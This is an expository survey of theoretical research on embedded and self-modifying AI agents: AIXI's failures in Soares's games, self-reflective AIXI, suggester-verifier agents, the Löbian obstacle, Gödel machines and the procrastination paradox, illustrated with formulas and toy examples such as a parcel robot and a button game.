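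One commenter on the original HeatingUp game suggested that Rob should run pointless calculations in every round and still cooperate most of the time. Omega would then learn nothing from the temperature, and might do better to stop punishing heat. This could work against an Omega that adapts, but the game's Omega openly follows one rule, under which only a cool Rob gets 2. Another commenter pointed out that people can't stop their brains from giving off heat by force of will either. Soares replied that a human weakness is no reason to accept the same weakness in an ideal agent.

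*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) later offered a better criticism, arguing that the game's outcome depends on what the agent controls. If a practical approximation of AIXI chooses which computations its hardware runs, it will learn from experience that some of them generate heat. If it has no such choice, the game is rather unfair to it, although it can still learn to predict that it will heat up.

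Wyeth prefers a version in which overheating makes the hardware carry out actions that the agent did not choose. He also gives a simpler example from Samuel Alexander, in which a robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site and radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. It never learns to avoid them, because it plans its future actions rather than predicting them. Alexander's example illustrates the problem better than the original game, because the agent can avoid the harm with an ordinary action, staying out of those rooms.

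### The dispute over the failure

Soares expected the objection that one can always invent a game to punish a particular agent. He replied that Omega trades with any robot that shows the pattern, whether or not it is AIXI*tl*, and that register r leaves room for any program to run afterwards. In his view, an intelligent agent that can change its own code, read Omega's program and play as often as it likes should eventually work out what to do.

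That last step rests on intuition, since nobody produced a general learner that wins. One commenter thought a general learner would do very badly, because if it started out knowing nothing about its world and could overwrite its own program, it would probably install something useless long before it had learned to be careful. The short program wins only because its author knew the rules. The commenter is probably right, but Soares needs only one winning program to refute the claim that AIXI*tl* beats every program within its limits. The game doesn't show whether a better general learner exists.

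Another commenter doubted that this was a failure. Some nuclear reactors are designed so that the reaction slows down as they heat up, which would be a failure only if they were meant to be bombs.

#### Connecting the output to the program

An obvious repair is to connect AIXI*tl*'s output to Rob's program registers, so that it can write a new program. Soares objects that the result is no longer AIXI*tl*. It follows AIXI's equations for one step, and then the program it wrote chooses the actions. The theorems about AIXI, such as those showing that its predictions improve with experience, assume that AIXI keeps choosing the actions, so there is no guarantee that the new program will have any model of its environment.

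A commenter blamed the part of the robot that translates AIXI*tl*'s output into commands. If that part could not produce the command "move right", no program could win, however intelligent, and one wouldn't blame the program. Soares answered that the optimality property is missing however this part is built. The commenter is right that this part causes the failure in the Precommitment game. But every agent inside a world needs some such part, and the theory of AIXI does not help in choosing one.

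#### Restoring AIXItl from a backup

The cleverest reply in the thread keeps AIXI*tl* intact and lets it write temporary programs. Each cycle has four stages:

1. Rob's machine passes a description of its own state to a "virtual" AIXI*tl*.
2. AIXI*tl* outputs a new program for the machine.
3. The machine saves a backup of its current state.
4. The machine runs the new program and then reloads the backup.

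To make this safe, the temporary programs must be written in a language in which every program halts. They must also have no access to the backup, and the machine ends each one with an instruction to reload the backup. AIXI*tl* receives an observation and chooses an action as usual, except that the observation is the state of a robot and the action is a program.

This seems to work against Omega. The backup can sit above the first eight registers, and register r can lead to the instruction that reloads it. The temporary language would have to allow Omega's wait loops, but those always end at the next step. So the claim that AIXI*tl* can never win holds only for the wiring that Soares described. It is less clear whether this version would ever try the right program, because of the weak exploration that *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* describes.

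The commenter acknowledged that AIXI*tl* still doesn't understand that it could die, and that it has no control over the backup. A nastier Omega could require the register holding the backup to be empty, and the scheme would then fail just as the original wiring did. The scheme moves the boundary between agent and world to the backup but doesn't remove it. The commenter went on to suggest that AIXI*tl*'s programs could contain their own procedures for saving and restoring it, which the machine would check before running them. But this check would require the machine to establish what a successor will do before giving it control.

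Soares thought someone could probably make a variant of this general kind useful, but he considered it a backwards way to study self-modification when one could start from a model designed for that purpose.

#### Learning about one's own body

The longest argument in the thread was about learning. AIXI considers every computable environment, including detailed simulations of a physical world with a robot in it. Suppose AIXI controls a robot in front of a mirror. It will see a machine whose arm moves whenever AIXI outputs the command to move an arm, and simulations that include this machine will predict AIXI's observations well. One commenter asked why AIXI could not learn from this that the machine matters to it, and then protect the machine.

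The obstacle is again the string of maxima in AIXI's formula. AIXI can learn a great deal about its own robot and still plan as though it would keep choosing actions after someone had rewritten the robot's program. In Soares's example, a cosmic ray is about to hit the memory in which AIXI*tl* runs. AIXI*tl* might notice that this memory matches its own calculations, but it would not pay a penny to protect it, because it assumes it will go on acting like AIXI.

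The commenter eventually conceded after he imagined a complete physical simulation of the robot, traced the signals through it, and found the point at which AIXI's choice replaces whatever the simulated robot would have output. After another exchange he was no longer sure he had the formula right, so the thread did not quite settle the matter.

Another commenter took an intermediate position, arguing that AIXI could plan a self-modification if it gave enough weight to environments in which a computable successor takes over from it. But those environments would need that weight before the first self-modification, when AIXI has not yet observed anything that would favour them over environments in which its outputs matter for ever.

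Soares describes a further problem for bounded agents. A predictor that considers only environments running for at most $t$ steps per turn needs more than $t$ steps per turn to go through them all. Any world that contains the predictor therefore also runs for more than $t$ steps per turn, so the predictor gives zero probability to its own existence.

### An AIXI that predicts its own actions

The thread contained arguments but no theorem. More than ten years later, Wyeth looked for a solid formal proof that AIXI fails as an embedded agent and couldn't find one, so Wyeth and Hutter investigated the question themselves. They gave the name Joint AIXI to the variant that predicts its own actions along with its observations.

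Ordinary AIXI considers programs that receive actions and return percepts (a percept is an observation together with a reward). Joint AIXI considers hypotheses that generate the whole history, actions included. If hypothesis $\nu_i$ starts with weight $w_i$, then after the history $h$ and the latest action $a$ its weight is

$$\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{\sum_j w_j\,\nu_j(ha)}$$

where $\nu_i(ha)$ is the probability that the hypothesis gave to everything up to and including that action. A hypothesis therefore gains weight by predicting the agent's actions well, even if it is no better than the others at predicting the world. This lets joint AIXI treat its own behaviour as evidence about its environment, but it can also lead joint AIXI astray.

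This happens in Wyeth and Hutter's copying world, where each percept repeats the agent's last action. Ordinary AIXI learns to predict these percepts because one of its hypotheses, with some initial weight $w$, is that the world copies actions. This hypothesis is never wrong, so the total probability that AIXI gives to the correct percepts never falls below $w$, which forces its predictions towards certainty. For joint AIXI, this total falls to zero along some infinite sequence of actions.

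It is only partly reassuring that no program can generate that sequence, because no program can generate AIXI's actions in general either. Those actions are harder to compute than any of AIXI's hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter found no useful guarantee about what the actions would look like, so they let an adversary choose them.

Joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than one, because some of the programs behind its hypotheses stop producing output. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to one removes the failure in deterministic worlds, whatever actions the agent takes. The problem remains open for worlds that involve chance. Wyeth and Hutter also describe a different mixture in which hypotheses gain weight only by predicting percepts. Up to a constant factor, this mixture always gives the true percepts at least as much probability as ordinary AIXI does, so it cannot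 fail in the copying world.

This partly supports the commenter who thought that AIXI could learn about its own body. From Rob's side of the channel, the repeated Precommitment game is a simple deterministic world, and a rescaled joint AIXI would learn to predict it. But it would still earn only \$1, because it too can write only to the output register.

### Trusting one's later choices

Wyeth's later work uses reflective oracles. If the hypotheses can consult one of these imaginary devices, the agent's own policy becomes one of the things it can learn to predict, which removes the reason for treating its actions as hostile. Wyeth calls the resulting agent self-reflective AIXI. It chooses its action at time $t$ by

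$$a_t\in\arg\max_{a}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma_i r_i\;\Big|\;h_{<t}\,a\Big]$$

where $\xi$ stands for the agent's beliefs about the whole history, $h_{<t}$ is the history so far and $\gamma_i$ is the weight given to the reward $r_i$. AIXI's formula has a maximum for every future action, while this one has a single maximum, for the present action. The agent treats all its later actions as events to predict.

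This agent can learn that it misbehaves in the radioactive rooms and stay out of them. Wyeth also considers hardware that occasionally replaces the chosen action with a random one, and argues that the agent then accounts for this noise when picking the best action. The wait loops in the Precommitment game are similar, since for a while something other than the agent issues Rob's commands. Self-reflective AIXI could at least represent that possibility, although it would still need an action that changed Rob's registers.

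The drawback is that the agent may not trust itself. Wyeth illustrates this with an example from another researcher, Diffractor. An agent on an island swims very well and would like to get to a second island, but would much rather stay where it is than drown. The best plan is to jump in and swim. But an agent that only predicts its later actions may suspect that once in the water it would choose to sink, so it doesn't jump and never learns that it would have swum.

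Wyeth tried to rule this out with an assumption of self-trust, which concerns probabilities and is different from the self-trust axiom of logic. The agent's beliefs must give a weight of at least $1-\delta$ to the real environment combined with the agent's actual policy. His theorem was that in a deterministic environment, a small enough $\delta$ makes the agent's policy as close to optimal as one likes. If the theorem held, an agent that predicted itself well enough could do nearly as well as one that planned its whole sequence of actions, even without AIXI's assumption that it controls all its future actions.

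But Wyeth has since added a note that the proof is broken, because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it never takes. The island example shows the gap. Suppose drowning is worth 0, staying 0.5 and reaching the second island 1. The agent gives 99% probability to staying, which it will in fact do, and 1% to jumping in and then sinking. Conditional on jumping, it is certain to sink under these beliefs, so it values jumping at 0 and stays. Its beliefs about itself satisfy the assumption with $\delta=0.01$, yet it gets 0.5 when it could have had 1. Making $\delta$ smaller doesn't help, because the assumption covers only what the agent actually does, and the agent never jumps.

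Wyeth doubts that the theorem is true as stated, but suggests that specially chosen "cooperative" oracles might repair it. One could also make the agent plan the whole sequence in advance, as AIXI does. It would then jump and swim, but it would also go back to the radioactive rooms.

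## An agent that must prove its successor is safe

Self-reflective AIXI chooses its present action and only predicts the later ones. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, had already removed the choice of present action. In their framework, the environment computes the agent, so the agent's actions, memory and next program are all events in the world. The only free choice is the programmers' choice of the initial program.

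### The next program as an output of the world

Let $\pi_t$ be the agent's program at time $t$, including whatever it has stored in memory. The value of a history of programs is

$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

Here $\pi_{<t}$ is the sequence of programs before time $t$, and $\rho$ gives the probability that the environment produces $\pi_t$ next. The utility $u$ is a number between 0 and 1 that rates the history so far, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$. In words, one takes every program the environment might produce next, adds the utility at that step to the value of everything afterwards, and averages the results by probability. The best agent is the initial program with the highest value, among those of at most $\tilde l$ bits:

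$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}}V(\pi_1)$$

The limit $\tilde l$ corresponds to how much code the programmers are prepared to write. It applies only to the first program, because the agent may grow once it is running.

Orseau and Ring reached this formula in two stages. They began with an agent that proposes its own next program, while the environment decides which program it gets. At this stage, an outside device with unlimited computing power still did the agent's computation. They then moved that computation into the environment. This made a separate time limit unnecessary, because the environment now determines how much the agent can compute before the next event.

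One example uses the Game of Life. The agent starts as a square patch of cells, and one pattern in the patch is its "heart". Utility is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid, can enter the patch and destroy the heart. The best initial patch is the one whose heart lasts longest on average, and it may have to detect and avoid gliders. After a while the patch may have drifted or spread so much that nobody can tell where the agent ends. $\pi_t$ is then just a name for the part of the world that the utility function depends on.

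This framework can represent the Precommitment game, in which two programs that issue the same commands earn different amounts, because $\rho$ depends on the programs themselves. It also allows much harsher worlds than Omega's. Orseau and Ring point out that for every agent there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1, so no agent can do as well as all the others in every environment.

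The formula defines the best program but gives no method for finding it. An agent that wants to improve itself has the same problem its programmers had, because its next version is another program to put into the world. AIXI can assume that its later versions will maximise expected reward, but an agent in this framework has to find a reason to believe that about its own later versions.

### A model with a single decision

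In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) reduced the framework to one decision. The agent makes one observation $o$ and chooses one action $a$, each from a finite set. The action covers everything the agent does in that step, from moving an arm to setting the contents of its own memory, so it also determines the agent's next program, which may be a new one or the old one.

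A function $EU(o,a)$, with values between 0 and 1, gives the expected utility of each action after each observation. It contains nearly everything the agent knows about the world. The agent has a definition of this function but only has to prove that one value is at least as large as another, which can be much easier than calculating them. For example, the parcel robot may be able to prove, without knowing how many parcels will arrive, that finishing a job sooner is no worse than finishing it later.

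The agent has a fallback policy $\pi_{fb}$, which assigns a default action to every observation. It also has a suggester, a program that tries to find something better. The suggester returns either an error or an action $a$ together with a formal proof, in some theory $T$, of the target theorem:

$$EU(o,a)\ \ge\ EU(o,\pi_{fb}(o))$$

In this design, called a suggester-verifier agent, a third component checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the suggested action. If the proof is invalid or the suggester returned an error, the agent takes the default action.

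With this design, nobody has to trust the suggester. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had asked for an AI that is probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, the suggester is the source of the benefit, and a fallback such as "do nothing", which is at least unlikely to destroy the world, covers the second requirement.

People who believe that $T$ proves only true statements have a short argument for building this agent. Whatever it observes, it either takes the default action or has a proof that its action is at least as good. It therefore never does worse than the fallback policy, as measured by $EU$. (If $EU$ describes the world badly, the proofs will be about the wrong world, and no amount of checking will help.)

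### Approving a successor of the same design

Suppose the suggester now proposes an action $a$ that would install a new suggester-verifier agent with its own suggester, fallback policy $\pi'_{fb}$ and theory $T'$. Let $\pi'$ be the successor's policy. To approve $a$, the present agent needs a proof of the target theorem for $a$. Fallenstein and Soares derive this theorem from three assumptions.

**Installation.** $T$ proves that after $a$ the successor will be in control, unless something breaks:

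$$EU(o,a)=P'(*)\,EU'_*+\sum_{o'}P'(o')\,EU'(o',\pi'(o'))$$

Here $P'(o')$ is the probability that the successor's observation will be $o'$, and $EU'$ gives the expected utility of its action. The star stands for a breakdown of the boundary between agent and environment. For example, if a shelf fell on the robot's computer, the successor's program would no longer describe what the robot does.

**Fallback.** $T$ proves that if the successor only ever used its fallback policy, the result would still be at least as good as the present fallback action:

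$$P'(*)\,EU'_*+\sum_{o'}P'(o')\,EU'(o',\pi'_{fb}(o'))\ \ge\ EU(o,\pi_{fb}(o))$$

**Self-trust.** $T$ proves that whatever $T'$ proves is true. More exactly, for every property $\varphi$ of whole numbers, $T$ proves

$$\forall n:\ \Box_{T'}\varphi(n)\to\varphi(n)$$

We can encode observations and actions as numbers, so this also covers statements about which actions are better than others. Installation and fallback are assumptions about the world, while self-trust concerns only the two theories.

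Suppose the parcel robot can either install the new program or use its present fallback, switching itself off, which is worth 0.42. If it installs the program, there is a 0.45 chance that the next parcel will be light, a 0.45 chance that it will be heavy, and a 0.1 chance of a breakdown, which is worth 0.

| What happens next | Probability | Value if the successor uses its fallback | Value if it proves a better action for light parcels |
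|---|---|---|---|
| Light parcel | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Heavy parcel | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Breakdown | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Expected value** | | **0.45** | **0.54** |

The new fallback policy alone gives $0.45\times0.6+0.45\times0.4=0.45$, so the fallback assumption holds. The derivation then takes four steps:

1. The successor's source code shows that for every observation $o'$, it will either take its fallback action or take an action that $T'$ proves to be at least as good.
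2. By the self-trust axiom, an action that $T'$ proves to be at least as good really is at least as good.
3. The successor's action is therefore at least as good as its fallback action in both cases. In the example, it is worth at least 0.6 with a light parcel and at least 0.4 with a heavy one.
4. Weighting these values by their probabilities and adding the breakdown term gives at least 0.45. By the installation assumption, the successor's actual expected value is $EU(o,a)$, so $EU(o,a)\ge0.45\ge0.42$. This is the target theorem.

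The robot can reach this conclusion without knowing what the successor's suggester will propose. If the suggester later proves that some action worth 0.8 is at least as good as the fallback for a light parcel, the expected value becomes 0.54. The robot can't count on the extra 0.09 in advance, so it will sometimes turn down a good offer. If a breakdown had probability 0.2 and each kind of parcel 0.4, the guaranteed value would be only 0.40. The robot would then switch itself off, even if installing the program would have been worth 0.48.

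### The step that fails

Three of the four steps only involve reading code and doing arithmetic, but step 2 infers that a statement is true because $T'$ proves it. The designers made the same kind of inference when they decided to build the robot, and they were entitled to it because they believed that $T$ was sound. It is natural to want the robot to reason about its successor just as they reasoned about the robot.

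If the successor uses the same theory, so that $T'=T$, the robot can't, because a consistent $T$ cannot prove the self-trust axiom about itself.

It is not enough to keep only the instances that step 2 uses, where $\varphi$ says that action $a'$ is at least as good as the fallback after observation $o'$. By Löb's theorem, $T$ can have this axiom for all observations and actions only if it already proves that every action is at least as good as the fallback after every observation. Fallenstein and Soares note that the new fallback would then be the worst of all possible policies. In the example, the robot might throw a light parcel across the room, which is worth 0.1, less than the fallback's 0.6, so the statement that $T$ would have to prove is false, and no sound theory proves it.

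If a theory includes the self-trust axiom about itself, the derivation succeeds. But such a theory is inconsistent, so it also proves the target theorem for every other action, including throwing the parcel. An ordinary theory such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, doesn't allow step 2, so the derivation stops there. Because of this Löbian obstacle, the suggester in the 2014 model has no valid proof to offer, and the robot switches itself off.

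The robot can approve a simple program that always follows $\pi'_{fb}$ and never looks for proofs, because the installation and fallback assumptions already give the value 0.45 without step 2. The obstacle prevents it from using the argument to approve the same program with a suggester and a proof checker added, even though people who trust $T$ can see that the addition never makes things worse. The same problem arises if the robot keeps its own program unchanged.

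In a world this small, the robot could avoid the obstacle by running the successor's suggester on both possible observations, checking any proofs it returned and using them as its own. It would need no self-trust axiom, because it would have the actual proofs. But a robot with a hundred on-off sensors has about $10^{30}$ possible observations. Even if it could get through them all, it would have to do all of its successor's reasoning before deciding whether to approve the successor. The obstacle therefore matters when an agent has to approve reasoning it has not seen yet, and getting such reasoning done is the usual reason for wanting a better successor.

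The robot could also approve a successor that reasons in a weaker theory, since a stronger theory can prove the self-trust axiom about a weaker one. But its theory would then get weaker with every rewrite.

### Tiling agents

The obstacle had first appeared in a simpler model. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) considered agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve similar ones in turn, like a pattern of tiles that repeats across a floor. Each new agent must also have the same goals as the one that approved it.

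These agents don't compare expected utilities. An agent takes an action only if it has proved that the action will either achieve its goal or change nothing of importance. Call such an action safe. A parent that is deciding whether to build a child can read the child's program and prove, for every action $b$ open to the child,

$$\text{the child takes } b\ \to\ \Box_T\,(b\text{ is safe})$$

But to build the child, the parent needs

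$$\text{the child takes } b\ \to\ b\text{ is safe}$$

The only difference is the box, and if the parent also reasons in $T$, Löb's theorem prevents it from removing the box.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff add the Vingean principle, that a parent should not have to know exactly what its child will do. If the parent can work out every action in advance, the child is hardly any smarter than the parent. The parent may check that the child's motors move only when the child has a valid proof, but it may not simulate the child to find out how they will move. This rules out running the child on every observation, and it is why both formulas cover every action $b$ rather than a particular one.

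A designer could write the trust into the parent's program by hand, so that the parent approves any child that acts only on proofs of safety in $T$ and applies the same rule to its own children. The parent can check this just by reading the child's code, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle. But the parent no longer has a proof that the child will be safe, and it would apply the rule just as readily if $T$ were unsound. The rule also ties every later generation to $T$, even if one of them finds better axioms. Finally, the rule allows a series of agents in which each generation follows it and leaves the actual work to the next, which is the failure that the button game isolates.

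The 2014 model adds chance, different possible observations and breakdowns, and replaces the all-or-nothing goals of 2013 with degrees of utility. The proof still fails at the same step, so those goals were not the cause.

### The Gödel machine

The idea of an agent that accepts only proven improvements is older than either model. Schmidhuber first published such a design in 2003. His *Gödel Machines* describes a computer that can rewrite any part of its own software once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The machine starts with two programs. One is an ordinary problem solver that interacts with the environment and may do so poorly. The other searches for proofs, using axioms about the hardware, the machine's initial software, the costs and rewards of its actions, the utility function and anything known about the environment.

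The searcher produces pairs, each made up of a rewriting program and a proof. It stops when it has proved a target theorem, which in simplified notation is

$$u(\text{switch at time }t_1)\ >\ u(\text{do not switch at time }t_1)$$

The time $t_1$ is slightly in the future because checking the proof and making the switch take time. The machine then runs the rewriting program, which may replace everything, including the searcher. This is a big difference from AIXI*tl*, which never changes its procedure for vetting programs. Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed version with $\ge$ instead of $>$, in which the machine makes any change it can prove harmless.

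Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem gives a reason for a machine to take the first improvement it finds instead of waiting for a better one. Not switching means continuing to search, so the utility of not switching already includes any better rewrites the searcher would find later. If switching now is provably better than not switching, it is also better than waiting for one of those. "Globally optimal" is a strong name for this result, which compares a rewrite only with waiting and not with every program that could exist.

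The theorem also assumes only that the machine's axioms are consistent, which isn't quite enough. Consistent axioms can still prove a false target theorem, and the machine would then make itself worse.

Schmidhuber asks what stops later rewrites from being destructive. He answers that the machine makes its first rewrite only if it has proved that the rewrite is useful given all the later ones it leads to. A proof of the target theorem would have to cover those later rewrites, which makes it so hard to find. The new machine will accept further rewrites whenever it has proofs for them, so to work out the new machine's value, the old one has to establish whether those proofs are reliable.

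#### Trouble on both sides of the inequality

Fallenstein and Soares treat the Gödel machine as a suggester-verifier agent with an unusual fallback policy. When it has no proof, it remains a suggester-verifier agent with the same fallback. They argue that this policy makes the target theorem hard to prove from both sides.

To show that a rewrite is good, the machine has to prove a lower bound on its successor's value. If the successor checks proofs in the same theory, the machine again needs the self-trust axiom to do this. The machine could restrict itself to successors with weaker theories, but Fallenstein and Soares find that undesirable.

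The machine also has to prove an upper limit on the value of not switching, and it can't. If it doesn't switch, it will go on accepting whatever its theory proves. It cannot prove that the theory is consistent, and an inconsistent theory proves everything. So for all the machine can prove, its suggester might one day happen to propose the best possible policy along with a "proof" that uses the inconsistency, and the checker would accept it. To adopt a rewrite worth 0.9, the machine must prove that not switching is worth less than 0.9, but it can't rule out this possibility. The relaxed version with $\ge$ doesn't help much, because the machine would still have to prove that not switching isn't worth 0.95.

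The parcel robot avoids this second problem because its fallback is to switch itself off. It can use its theory to assign a value to switching off without judging any future proofs.

This argument explains why one particular proof fails, but it doesn't show that a Gödel machine can never improve itself. Schmidhuber says it is easy to devise simple tasks in which the target theorem has a short proof. His less trivial example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. The machine might easily prove that this rewrite is worth the small effort of installing it, without calculating either utility. But finding the next rewrite sooner only helps if that rewrite is an improvement, so even this example seems to need some trust in later proofs. The difficulty goes away if the task ends before the machine can rewrite itself again.

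Schmidhuber accepts that his machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove. He thinks this should not worry anyone, because without a proof "humans cannot do much either." His argument is reasonable for obscure mathematical truths, but it fits the Löbian obstacle poorly. A person who believes that $T$ is sound can justify the parcel robot's successor in four steps. The robot can find the same steps but can't use them, because $T$ does not prove that $T$ is sound.

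A Gödel machine is also less embedded than it looks. Orseau and Ring observe that it can rewrite its own code but cannot predict that someone else, such as an engineer installing a new sensor, will do so. Letting outsiders submit new code with a proof that it is better would cover only the changes that the machine accepts.

### Whether formal proof is to blame

The obstacle may also affect agents that aren't built out of formal logic. Fallenstein and Soares accept that formal logic is a bad tool for reasoning about the physical world, and nobody expects a robot to find its way around a warehouse by proving theorems. But they think it is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, and they expect a self-improving AI to use something like it whenever it needs to be very sure what a future version will do.

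The more often an agent rewrites itself, the surer it needs to be that each rewrite is safe. Suppose each rewrite has a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the agent's goals, which would be excellent by the standards of ordinary software testing. After a million independent rewrites, the chance that the goals are still intact is about 37%. Careful informal reasoning is unlikely to reduce the risk per rewrite much below one in a million. A proof could do so for mistakes in the code, but not for a wrong axiom about the hardware.

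Fallenstein and Soares also argue that similar problems will arise for agents that don't use formal proofs. Their evidence is the button game, in which an agent keeps putting off a simple task because it trusts its later self to do it. The agent's mistaken reasoning can be put in everyday language and requires only enough trust in the successor. They add that a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which replaced proofs with probabilities to avoid the Löbian obstacle, has almost the same fault.

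This is good evidence that self-reference causes trouble outside formal logic, but it concerns agents that trust their successors too much. The Löbian obstacle is the opposite problem, in which an agent can't trust a trustworthy successor, and here the objection has more force. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Löb's theorem is about what a theory proves, and an agent that only needs to find its successor reliable enough never has to prove the self-trust axiom.

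Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves. Demski and colleagues sketch some basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it had observed anything. Löb's theorem is therefore an obstacle for agents that insist on proof, but not for every agent that reasons about its successor. Using probabilities instead of proofs still does not guarantee that an agent will trust its successor a sensible amount. Wyeth's agent on the island uses no formal proofs, yet it stays on the shore because it expects its later self to stop swimming.

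## The button game and the procrastination paradox

Wyeth's agent on the island trusts its later self too little, but a game with a single button shows that an agent can also trust its later self too much. The agent's only goal is to press the button at some step, no matter which. The game never ends, and at each step the agent can press or wait. If it waits, its program stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step.

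Fallenstein and Soares imagine the agent reasoning that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found an argument that it can wait again and the button will still be pressed. It concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it waits. The same program reaches the same conclusion at every later step, so the agent never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox, after people who always plan to do a job later.

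The mistake is in "either way". If the agent waits again at the next step, it has only an argument that the press will come, and that argument relies on another one a step later. If every step defers to the next like this, the button is never pressed. A commenter on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a post about a probabilistic version of the game, compares this to a proof by induction without a base case.

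### The game as a formal model

The game fits easily into the suggester-verifier model, in which an agent takes a suggested action only with a checked proof that it is at least as good as the fallback. There is one observation $\hat o$ and there are two actions, 1 for pressing and 0 for waiting. The fallback is to press. If $\pi$ is the agent's own policy, the values are

$$EU(\hat o,1)=1,\qquad EU(\hat o,0)=EU(\hat o,\pi(\hat o))$$

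Pressing is worth 1, and waiting is worth whatever the same agent's next action is worth. If the agent's policy is to press, waiting one step is also worth 1. But if its policy is to wait, the equation for waiting becomes $EU(\hat o,0)=EU(\hat o,0)$, which any value satisfies. Given the goal, waiting forever should be worth 0, but the equation allows 1 just as well.

To wait, the agent needs a proof that $EU(\hat o,0)\ge EU(\hat o,1)$. Suppose its theory $T$ has the full self-trust axiom about itself. The proof then goes like this:

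1. The agent's source code shows that at the next step it will either press, or wait because $T$ proves that waiting is at least as good as pressing.
2. If it presses, its next action is worth 1.
3. If it waits, then by the self-trust axiom waiting really is at least as good as pressing, so its next action is again worth at least 1.
4. Waiting now is therefore worth at least 1, which is as good as pressing.

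The suggester offers this proof, the checker accepts it, and the agent waits. The same thing happens at every later step.

An agent that reasons in an ordinary theory such as ZFC can't take the third step. Its suggester can't supply a valid proof, so the agent uses its fallback and presses at once. This is overcautious, because the agent could have waited a step and pressed then, but the button does get pressed. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle is how ZFC avoids the procrastination paradox, and that anyone who removes the obstacle must take care not to bring the paradox back.

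A cleverer suggester couldn't get the ZFC agent to wait by some other route, provided that ZFC is consistent and the model explicitly assigns a value of 0 to never pressing. The suggester is deterministic and sees the same observation every time, so if it once offered a valid proof that waiting is as good as pressing, it would offer that proof at every step and the agent would wait forever. ZFC can prove this, so it would also prove that waiting is worth 0, which contradicts the suggester's proof.

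The agent with the full self-trust axiom has no such protection, because its theory is inconsistent and so proves everything. A consistent theory would not necessarily prevent the endless waiting, though, because the informal argument requires only enough trust in the next agent, and some consistent systems provide that trust.

### Consistent theories that wait forever

One way to avoid the contradiction is to give each agent a different theory. Suppose there is an endless sequence of theories $T_0, T_1, T_2,\ldots$, each of which includes ordinary arithmetic and proves that whatever the next one proves is true. Then no theory has to trust itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff introduced a consistent sequence of this kind in 2013. Fallenstein points out in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that its theories are unsound.

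In the button game, suppose agent $n$ presses the button at step $n$ unless it can prove in $T_n$ that some later agent will press. Agent $n$ can prove that agent $n+1$ will either press or have a proof in $T_{n+1}$ that a still later agent will press. Since $T_n$ trusts $T_{n+1}$, agent $n$ can conclude that some later agent presses in either case, so it waits. Every other agent reasons the same way, so no agent ever presses.

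$T_0$ now proves that some agent will press. It also proves, for each particular number $n$, that agent $n$ will wait, because it can check the proof that agent $n$ acted on. No contradiction follows, because a proof is finite and can't combine infinitely many facts about individual agents. But the statements can't all be true of the ordinary whole numbers.

A model of a theory is an interpretation that makes all of the theory's theorems true. Every model of $T_0$ is nonstandard, meaning it contains extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary whole number. In such a model, an agent presses the button at a step numbered with one of these extra numbers, but no such step ever arrives.

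In *The Procrastination Paradox*, a note from MIRI's December 2013 research workshop, Yudkowsky presents a general result by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong, which he calls the Procrastination Theorem. If every theory in an infinite sequence extends Peano arithmetic and proves the next one sound, then all of the theories have only nonstandard models.

A reader of Fallenstein's post *Results from MIRI's December workshop* noticed that the proof also assumes that arithmetic can define the sequence of theories. Fallenstein agreed. This is a minor restriction here, because an agent that used the sequence would have to be able to compute it, and arithmetic can define any sequence that a program can compute.

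Consistency is therefore too weak a requirement for an agent that relies on its successors. The agent's theory can be free of contradictions and still prove that the button will be pressed when it never is.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász tried a different kind of self-trust, which MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) introduces. Their starting point was Alfred Tarski's theorem that an expressive language cannot contain a predicate for its own truth, because one could use it to write "this sentence is false". They replaced truth with probability. A function $P$ assigns a probability to every sentence, and the language has a symbol for $P$, so that sentences can also be about their own probabilities. For any fractions $a$ and $b$, the function satisfies

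$$\text{if } a<P(\varphi)<b,\ \text{ then } P\big(a<P(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner)<b\big)=1$$

The corner marks around $\varphi$ form a name for that sentence. The system assigns probability 1 to every true statement that one of its probabilities lies strictly between two fractions, but it may be unable to determine the exact probability.

This small vagueness prevents a contradiction. Let $G$ be the sentence "$G$ has a probability below 0.4". If $P(G)$ were 0.3, the system would be certain that $P(G)$ was below 0.4, which is what $G$ states, so $P(G)$ would have to be 1. If $P(G)$ were 0.5, the system would be certain that $G$ was false, so $P(G)$ would have to be 0. The same reasoning rules out every value except 0.4. The system can then place $P(G)$ in any range around 0.4, however narrow, but it can't tell whether $P(G)$ is slightly below 0.4.

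Christiano and his colleagues proved that such a function exists but did not show how to compute one. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* later described a version that a program can approximate with successive guesses that converge.

The approach looked like a promising way around the Löbian obstacle, because an agent could trust its own beliefs almost completely without becoming inconsistent. But Fallenstein found in 2014 that it runs into almost the same form of the procrastination paradox as proof-based systems do.

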